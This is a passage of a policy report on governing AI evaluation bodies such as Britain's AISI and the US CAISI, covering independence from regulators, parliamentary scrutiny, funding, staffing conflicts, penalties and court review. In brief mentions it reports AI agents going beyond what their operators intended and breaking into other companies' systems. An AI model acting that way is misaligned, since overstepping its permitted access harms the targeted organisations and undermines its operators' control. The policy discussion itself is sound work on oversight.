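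A similar distinction would work for AI. The evaluator should pass test results and computer logs to the regulator because, like the film, they exist whether or not anyone at the company is candid. An engineer's account of a mistake is more like the pilot's statement, so the evaluator should not share it with the regulator unless the company has lied to the evaluator or deliberately hidden something. The regulator could still investigate the mistake with its own powers.

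The FDA shows that a body can test claims and punish companies without losing the information it needs. Drug companies send it large files, including unfavourable results, because they cannot sell a drug without approval. They also ask its advice long before they apply. Even so, as part of a $3 billion settlement in 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA.

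Financial regulators go further and make candour a duty. British financial firms must tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. In 2013 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, fined the insurer Prudential £30 million, partly because it had not told the regulator early enough about a planned takeover in Asia. A rule like this makes companies less likely to withhold information, but it also encourages them to send every answer through their lawyers.

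So enforcement probably reduces the information that people volunteer about their own mistakes, but has much less effect on evidence that a company must supply to get a product approved. The EU's experience with AI is too recent to add much. The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, but ordinary corporate caution could explain that just as well as fear of a fine could.

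AI evaluators need both test results and candid accounts from developers. If the law gives them the right copy of a model, they can measure its ability to break into a network without the developer's opinion. They depend more on candour to learn about a near miss inside the company, or a strange result that an engineer could not explain. Britain would therefore do better to keep AISI separate from the regulator, provided that the regulator can order a test and receive the results. If AISI could decline to help the regulator for fear of upsetting developers, the separation would protect the companies more than the public.

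### Answering to legislators

An independent evaluator still needs outside scrutiny of how well it does its job. In a small example of how difficult this can be, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite until September. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be unavailable. Byrne told de Zoete that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to work with it.

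De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him beside the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant. Under the government's long-standing rules, civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. If an MP had asked de Zoete whether Britain needed a testing law, he would have had to give the government's position, whereas the director of a statutory body could give a personal view.

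Earlier that afternoon the committee had heard from Geoffrey Irving, who had led AISI's research before co-founding a company called Resolution, and who was free to say what he thought. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026), which should give AISI more regular scrutiny.

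Regular parliamentary hearings would suit an evaluator better than urgent letters after something has gone wrong. A committee could ask which models AISI had tested, which developers had refused access, and whether ministers had delayed a report. It could hear secret details in private. But MPs should not be able to order a particular result or demand a list of weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed, since Parliament can misuse an evaluator as easily as ministers can.

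Independence without scrutiny can also hide conflicts of interest. By statute, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious British research, has unusual freedom from ministers and is exempt from freedom of information law. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep his ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her September letter. She asked Narayan what checks the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding Clifford from certain decisions.

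An evaluator can also have accidents. In his statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about several AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one in an incident that AISI had reported. The minister responsible for AISI was therefore also the one explaining its accident to Parliament. If AISI became the regulator as well, it would have to judge its own conduct by the rules it enforced on developers. Even a purely technical AISI should have an outside investigator for such incidents, with access to its logs and the right to publish a report.

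## Funding, staffing and dependence on industry

An evaluation body still depends on others for money, staff and equipment, even if the law protects its director and reports. The main ways to pay for testing are annual appropriations from the legislature, a levy on the whole industry, and a fee for each model a developer submits.

| | Who can punish the body by cutting its money | What the method rewards |
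|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Ministers and legislators | Work the current government values |
| Industry levy | Whoever sets the levy; also the payers, if there are few | Steady work, sometimes on a larger scale than necessary |
| Fee per application | Companies that submit less; legislators when the fees need renewing | Speed and volume |

### Yearly votes of public money

Parliament votes AISI's money each year as part of a department's budget. In October 2025, DSIT planned to give the institute £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, down from £66 million in 2025–26 (DSIT, 2025). The money was meant to maintain current operations, so AISI would have had to absorb four years of inflation on a smaller budget. DSIT also reserved the right to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". That rule is sensible for research grants but less suited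 to an evaluator, whose most valuable result may be one that ministers did not want.

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, that would bring AISI's budget to about £100 million a year. The increase followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The government could reverse it just as quickly after a year without such incidents or under a new Chancellor.

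CAISI has much less money. It received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about 0.5 per cent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The House bill to establish CAISI by statute would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. Roll Call reports that he withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

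Public funding does not remove industry influence. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding. OpenAI may only want a competent tester, but an office that relies on a developer's lobbying to pay its staff has a reason not to annoy that developer.

The main argument for a yearly vote on funding is that it lets elected politicians compare the value of AI testing with that of hospitals or policing, and cut a body that wastes money.

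### A levy on the industry

The Financial Conduct Authority raised about £780 million in 2025–26 from around 42,000 firms, an average of less than £20,000 each. It groups firms by type of business and charges larger ones more, judging size by measures such as an insurer's premiums. The authority sets the fees itself after consulting the industry. No single firm's departure would reduce its budget much. The authority has little financial reason to fine anyone, because it keeps only enough of the penalties to cover its enforcement costs and passes the rest to the Treasury.

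Firms complain that a regulator has little reason to economise when it decides how much they pay. A parliamentary committee could approve an AI evaluator's budget for several years at a time. That would restrain spending without letting anyone cut the budget in response to a particular report.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how a protected budget can still fail. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap originally set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the constitutional rule that the government may spend public money only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by 7 to 2 in May 2024. Justice Thomas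 wrote that a law is an appropriation if it identifies the source and purpose of the money.

The administration and Congress both moved to cut the bureau's funding anyway. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the cap to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and Vought asked for $145 million in January 2026.

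The funding rule freed the bureau from a yearly vote in Congress but did not protect it from its director, whom the president can dismiss. An AI evaluator should therefore receive its levy on a fixed date, in an amount set by a fixed formula, whether or not its director asks for it.

### Application fees and review deadlines

American drug companies agreed to pay for the FDA's reviews because they wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies pay fees and the FDA commits to targets for review times. The original targets were to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. The standard target later fell to ten months. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and median approval times for standard drugs fell by about a third between 1993 and 2001.

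Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug after a full review. But application fees supply only a fifth of the revenue under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The rest comes from an annual charge on approved drugs, so the system now works more like a levy. Congress requires the FDA's ordinary appropriation to stay above a set level, which prevents fees from simply replacing public money.

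Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authorization runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the next set of targets with the industry and send Congress the result. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers. The companies paying for reviews therefore help decide how fast the reviewers must work, although no company can use the renewal to buy a particular decision.

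Deadlines may affect the quality of decisions as well as their speed. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used approval records going back to 1950 to show that once the FDA had deadlines, its approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the strongest kind.

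Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA economists, including Clark Nardinelli, later reported errors in the study's data and found no statistically significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged errors and published corrected estimates. These showed a weaker link, but they maintained that it still held.

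Difficult applications are more likely to take until the deadline, so even a solid link would not prove that haste caused the problems. But Nicholas Downing's study of safety problems found a similar pattern. A modest deadline effect therefore seems likely, though the original figure of 5.5 is an unreliable estimate of its size.

An AI evaluator with 45 days per model would face similar pressure, especially if a missed deadline let the developer launch. The evaluator could publish the date it finished each report and any serious faults that appeared later. Outsiders could then check for the pattern that Carpenter and his colleagues reported.

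A fee per model would also be awkward to administer. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or roughly a dozen a year since it began. If fees had to cover AISI's whole budget, including its research, the fee per model would be about £5 million on a budget of £60 million a year and about £8 million on £100 million. Developers would have a reason to call a new model an update, and the evaluator would have the opposite incentive. Nobody would pay for tests on an open model from a foreign company with no British business.

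### What a levy would cost five developers

A levy on the five largest developers would avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. If AISI needed £100 million a year and the five shared the bill equally, each would pay £20 million. Companies that spend billions of pounds a year on computing could afford that.

A levy with so few payers is vulnerable to one of them leaving. Suppose the five developers split the £100 million in proportion to revenue, and the largest paid £40 million. If it left the British market, either the other four would have to pay two-thirds more to cover the gap, or AISI would lose 40% of its income. Evaluators would know this when they wrote a report that might lead the largest developer to leave.

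The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a similar problem because it must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. As reactors closed, the owners of the remaining ones worried that they would have to cover the same costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor. A cap protects the companies that pay, but someone else must cover any shortfall.

A small group of payers can also bargain together, as American accounting firms did in 2000 when they refused to pay for special reviews. A compulsory levy would rule out refusing to pay, but five developers could still lobby together for a smaller budget.

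A law could address most of these problems by having the Treasury cover any shortfall automatically and letting the evaluator hold a year's costs in reserve. It could also add payers by charging large cloud companies and businesses that sell products built on frontier models. A separate body could collect the money and keep each company's share secret, as is done to fund advertising regulation in Britain.

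### Competing for staff

AISI has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering posts in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000, and its staff also receive shares. San Francisco's high cost of living explains only part of the difference.

AISI has recruited well despite this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies offer. They also call the technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Some of these people are drawn by public service and by early access to models that few outsiders can study. If developers withheld their models, AISI would find it harder to attract staff as well as to do useful testing.

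Better pay would be expensive for AISI but cheap by the industry's standards. Giving 100 technical staff another £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year before employer taxes. That is a third of the £60 million DSIT had planned for the institute, but no more than each developer would pay if they split a £100 million levy equally. A statutory body could also set salaries outside the civil service scales, as the Financial Conduct Authority does.

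CAISI's position is harder. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In 2025 most federal employees on the general pay scale could earn no more than $195,200. The House bill on CAISI would also cap how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because the right number was not yet clear.

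Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by building them. The AI Security Institute lists a research director, Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind. Staff also leave government institutes for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. An evaluator that refused to hire from developers would struggle to understand their models. Banning staff from later joining developers would make it hard to hire anyone. Evaluators therefore need ways to limit the favours that staff might do for past or future employers.

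### Free models and borrowed tests

Evaluators depend on developers for model access as well as staff. Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, and developers usually supply the model for free. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. These gifts are less worrying than cash, because an evaluator can use them only for its work. But a developer can still limit how much testing takes place by withdrawing them.

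The British government is extending this kind of dependence. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The two companies will supply up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources, though the credits probably cost them much less than their stated value because they are for the companies' own products. Once the lab's scientists have built their methods around those products, switching to a competitor will be slow. The lab's main job is to detect biological threats, but if it ever had to say which models made those threats worse, it would have to assess the products of two of its largest supporters.

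A testing law could require each developer to supply a set amount of free model use for every evaluation, rather than leaving free access voluntary. AISI also has priority access to public computing, which helps it develop its own tools and test open models. Closed models, however, normally run on the developer's machines.

Evaluators may also get their tests from industry. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Such a partnership gives a small office expertise it could not afford to hire. But Scale has sold services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. There is no sign that this influenced DualChem,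 but CAISI should at least check that Meta's engineers have not seen the questions.

AISI built its own software for running tests, called Inspect, and gives it away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Sharing the software spreads the cost of good tools among public bodies, and no AI developer can withdraw them.

### The ARIA chair's job at Anthropic

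The dispute over ARIA, Britain's research funding agency, tested whether recusal, or stepping back from certain decisions, can manage a conflict of interest. In a letter to Chi Onwurah's committee, the science minister, McDonald (2026), said officials learned on 31 July that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could keep both roles, but would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use inside information to help the company.

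Clifford's new job became public on 2 September, Onwurah objected on 4 September, and Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November for an orderly handover. During that time, ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the restrictions. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for future conflicts. His reply to Onwurah did not give an example of a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

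Recusal works best when a conflict affects a small part of someone's job. Much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI, according to the House of Commons letter. The problem would be worse at an AI evaluator, where a director who also worked for a developer would have to avoid tests of that company and its competitors, leaving them able to do very little of the job. The law should forbid senior staff at an AI evaluator from holding a second role at a developer.

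### Cooling-off and disclosure rules

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they join a company they have overseen. In the United States, a bank examiner who has had senior responsibility for a bank must usually wait a year before working for it. Congress passed the rule in 2004, after an examiner who had overseen Riggs Bank took a job there. Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money.

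British rules for ministers and senior officials have been easier to ignore. Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. The committee that vetted such jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until he had been out of office for two years, but it could not punish anyone who broke its conditions. The government abolished the committee that month and gave its work to two other bodies.

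The evidence on whether the prospect of a future job corrupts officials is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of lawyers at the American stock-market regulator. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning difficult cases impressed future employers. By contrast, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts gave more generous ratings to companies that later hired them, particularly just before they moved.

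These findings are compatible, because an evaluator could impress every developer by finding clever ways around safeguards and still be lenient with the one that had just offered a job. The most useful rule would therefore take effect before the evaluator leaves. American officials are already barred from working on matters that affect an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. An AI evaluation body could adopt the same rule and require staff to report any approach from a developer immediately.

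Waiting periods can also discourage officials from seeking higher pay or promotion. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied an American restriction that applies only to federal employees paid above a threshold. They found that salaries bunched just below that threshold, apparently because some regulators gave up higher pay to stay free to move to industry. A rule that applied only to the most senior AI evaluators might likewise make good technical staff avoid promotion.

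A two-year ban would put off many young researchers, because their skills could be out of date by the end of it. Six months on full pay would be more reasonable, since confidential knowledge about a particular model also goes out of date quickly. Those six months would cost the evaluator £72,500 for someone earning £145,000. If 20 people on that salary left each year, the annual total would be £1.45 million, which AISI could afford.

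Medicine relies more on disclosure. The FDA's outside advisers must report their financial interests, and the agency can exclude them or let them take part with a waiver. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 drug advisers from 1997 to 2011. Advisers with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for its drug. Those who served on an advisory board only for that company had about five times the odds. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

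For AI, this suggests that an expert who has worked with several developers may be a safer choice than one who has worked with only one. Excluding every expert with a conflict of interest might also change fewer decisions than people expect. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding members with conflicts from FDA advisory meetings would have made votes less favourable to the drugs, but would not have reversed any majority.

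Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, helped by advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Stating at the end of an AI safety report that its author used to work for the developer could have the same effect.

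American law requires more than disclosure from credit-rating agencies. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose securities they recently rated, the agency must review those ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced. Similarly, when an employee of an AI evaluator joins a developer, colleagues could recheck that person's recent work on the developer's models against the original logs. The law would need to require developers to keep copies of replaced models available for retesting.

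## Penalties, personal liability and court review

A developer can still refuse to co-operate with a well-funded evaluator whose staff have no conflicts of interest, so the law needs penalties that deter refusal. A high maximum fine is not enough, because officials may be afraid to impose it, the company may earn the money back within minutes, or a court may overturn it.

### The enforcement ladder

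*The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, is the best-known account of how regulators should combine persuasion and punishment. In their model, the regulator starts with persuasion, takes a tougher step each time the company refuses to comply, and eases off once it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite draw the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

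Suppose a developer has given evaluators an incomplete copy of its model. An AI regulator might have these steps available:

| Step | What the regulator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Asks for the full copy by a deadline | Outsiders cannot tell whether it worked |
| Public notice | Publishes the failure | Customers may not care |
| Fine | Charges the company, perhaps daily | May cost less than complying |
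| Restriction | Limits who can use the model, or for what | Needs constant checking |
| Withdrawal | Orders the company to stop offering the model | Harms users who rely on it |
| Prosecution | Asks a court to convict the company or an executive | Slow, with a high standard of proof |

In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a firm loses its licence only after prosecution has failed. An AI regulator might need to withdraw a licence sooner, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has committed no crime.

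The intermediate penalties make the threat of the most severe one credible. A regulator that can only close a business will rarely do it, and the business knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use would be just as hard to justify if the developer had only submitted a document late. A threat to block new customers, or to switch off the model's ability to run code, would be more credible.

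Companies can also gain by negotiating slowly, since delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Rising penalties remove that advantage. A company that expects them to keep rising has good reason to settle early, so a regulator that can credibly threaten its most severe penalty seldom needs to impose it.

Some evidence supports this pattern. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law and found a group they called "benign big guns". These agencies could take over banks, stop production on oil rigs or keep a new drug off the market, but they rarely used such powers or prosecuted anyone. However, the data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may be timid. Braithwaite also cites more recent studies in *Responsive regulation*, including a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey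 and colleagues, which found the clearest effects on corporate crime where regulators combined several measures.

Braithwaite also watched inspectors at work in coal mines and nursing homes. Managers took friendly inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The regulator's power to force head office to act gave them a reason to do this. A safety engineer at an AI company might use a regulator the same way, so the power to punish can encourage people to share some information even as it discourages them from sharing other kinds.

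*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) sets out several criticisms of escalating sanctions step by step, including three that apply to frontier AI. Gradual escalation may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may need to start with some of its strongest sanctions. Returning to milder measures is difficult once punishment has soured the relationship. And competition or an industry's culture may influence a company far more than its regulator does. A regulator should send a letter about a missing document, but it should be able to order a company to immediately stop an AI agent that is breaking into outside computers.

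### What a fine costs a developer

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing that November. At that rate, about $68 billion a year, the company would take in $1 million in about eight minutes, and 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

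This is only an illustration, partly because EU fines are based on the previous financial year's turnover, which makes a large difference for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, its yearly turnover would be $5.6 billion, and the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million.

In the simplest theory of deterrence, a company obeys the law if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Suppose the law requires a 30-day wait before release, and a developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue launches on day five. If the new model brings in a tenth of its sales, the extra 25 days are worth about $466 million in revenue. If a quarter of that is profit the company would otherwise have lost, it gains about $116 million.

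| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
| $1 million a day for 25 days | $25 million | Too small even if certain |
| 3% of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 69% |
| 3% of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 6% |

The daily figure is the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so a court could impose a higher penalty. The two percentages are taken from the EU's ceiling on fines, although the AI Act has no waiting period. Regulators rarely impose the maximum.

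The calculation also leaves out motives other than this month's profit. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large companies that had been through public scandals, and found that they cared deeply about their reputations even when profits had not suffered. But a developer that believes a month's lead could decide who dominates the industry might pay almost any fine. Besides imposing a fine, a law could take away the profits of an early release and let a court stop the sales.

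### Named managers in British finance

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and the executive who chose to launch early may keep a bonus for doing so. After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. A bank must assign each important responsibility to a named manager, and a regulator must approve the appointment. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

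TSB's failed computer upgrade is probably the most useful case for AI. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' data to a new system, which immediately began to fail, affecting all its branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready, without making sure that TSB had checked this properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. The bank itself had paid £48.65 million.

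An AI developer could likewise name one executive to sign a statement that evaluators have received the right copy of the model and that the company has fixed the faults they found. If the executive signed without checking, a regulator would already know who was responsible.

But British regulators have seldom punished senior managers. In their first case under the regime, in 2018, they fined the Barclays chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 (GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*) for trying to identify a whistleblower. Hickman's *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023) calls the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's yearly pay. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that between 2022 and October 2024 the FCA closed 28 senior-manager cases without action and acted in two.

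Few cases could mean that the regime works or that managers have little to fear. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the regulator was assessing its own regime, and firms had an obvious reason to answer favourably. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry, who disagreed about what the low number of cases meant. Some said managers now took more care and documented decisions better, while others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. The interviewees did not report that banks had to pay "danger money" to fill senior posts.

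That fear of blame would be a problem if it spread to the engineers whose candid accounts evaluators need. A law could limit it by making only a few executives personally liable. Experience in finance also supports a narrow rule. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out ministers' plans to halve the regime's burden, partly by repealing the statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year, while keeping senior managers individually accountable.

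Parliament also made it a crime in 2013 for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. A lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* thought a successful prosecution very unlikely, because prosecutors would have to prove so many things. Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, warn that the offence will stop worrying managers if nobody is prosecuted or the prosecutions fail. A crime of recklessly causing an AI catastrophe would have the same weakness, and prosecutors could use it only after the catastrophe. Lying to an evaluator would be easier to prove, and a court could punish it before anyone was hurt.

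### Executives of food and drug companies

American food and drug law is harsher on executives. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had relied on a subordinate to deal with the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so.

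Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive intended the violation or even knew about it. The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony if the executive meant to defraud or mislead. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive order on overcriminalization* (2025) notes that this includes misleading the FDA. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

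The penalties can be more serious than Park's. A judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months in prison each after eggs from the Iowa company they ran caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2017, which left the doctrine in force, as Liskow's *Supreme Court's decision not to take certiorari in United States v. DeCoster* explains. Ropes & Gray's *FDA enforcement review* (2026) describes the March 2025 guilty pleas of three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, whose blood tests for lead had given falsely low results.

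The government has since become less willing to bring such cases. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to consider civil enforcement before prosecuting people for offences that require no proof of intent. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) quotes the order as calling such offences "generally disfavored". The order does not repeal the law, but it may lead the FDA to refer fewer cases to prosecutors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Is this the death knell of strict liability crimes*.

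For AI, the Park doctrine would suit a simple duty that a chief executive can make sure the company meets, such as not releasing a model before the evaluator has reported. It would be unfair to convict a chief executive for failing to foresee an ability that the company's scientists and the government's evaluators had both missed.

### Appeals and urgent orders

Companies and executives need a way to challenge these penalties, and the law can give courts more or less power to change them. In Britain, a person the FCA punishes can have the Upper Tribunal hear the evidence afresh. The FCA banned Staley from senior posts for approving a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and he took the case to the tribunal. In 2025 it upheld the ban but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. Judicial review, the usual route where no statute provides an appeal,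 is narrower because the judge asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

Under the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines on developers. In the United States, an agency may not be able to impose some fines itself. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the stock-market regulator seeks a financial penalty. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring an AI agency to sue for fines in an ordinary court, though suing would be slower.

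A court case can easily last longer than an AI model stays in use, so the most important ruling may be a temporary one. In September 2024 the European Commission revoked its approval of Ocaliva, a liver drug, because a trial had failed to confirm its benefit. The manufacturer went to court and within days had the revocation suspended, which kept the drug on sale until the court lifted the suspension that November. According to Citeline's *Misdemeanor Charges Drive FDA's Park Doctrine Enforcement*, the company would have had to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm.

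A suspension of that length would take up a good part of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. A developer can argue that the harm to it is irreparable because it usually cannot recover lost sales from the government. American judges also consider whether the company is likely to win and where the public interest lies.

An AI law could keep a restriction in force during an appeal but guarantee a hearing within, say, two weeks. Fines are less urgent, so a company could wait to pay until the appeal ends.

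Regulators also lose cases because they acted unfairly. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the financial industry from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over suspected links to nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not let the bank respond first and had no good reason for singling it out from similar banks. A regulator that withdrew one developer's model but ignored an equally dangerous one from a rival could lose in the same way.

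### How far American judges defer to an agency

For forty years, under a ruling called *Chevron*, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

The change affects how courts review definitions more than how they review test results. Suppose a law requires a new test whenever a developer "substantially modifies" a model, and an agency applies it to a developer that has loosened a filter. A judge would decide whether "substantially modifies" covers loosening a filter. But if the agency found that the looser filter doubled the success rate of attacks, the judge would normally accept that finding as long as the evidence reasonably supported it.

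*Loper Bright* also allows Congress to expressly give an agency discretion. A statute could let the agency set the testing threshold by regulation, within stated limits. Judges would then check that the agency had stayed within those limits and explained its choice. If an agency instead claimed the power to block AI models under an older, general statute, that claim would be much harder to defend in court, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it grants power over a question of great economic and political importance.

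### Free speech and trade secrets

The US Constitution restricts the government from compelling speech as well as from censoring it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Developers could cite that ruling to challenge a law that required them to publish their opinions about risk. A requirement to publish plain facts, such as the number of days an evaluator had with the model, would be easier to defend.

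A ban on release could also be challenged as a restriction on speech, because courts have treated computer code as speech. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the software did and not at any idea it expressed. A government could use the same argument to defend a ban on a model that breaks into computers. Its case would be weaker if officials objected to the model's political answers.

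The dispute over trade secrets is already in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said the datasets were valuable because they were not public.

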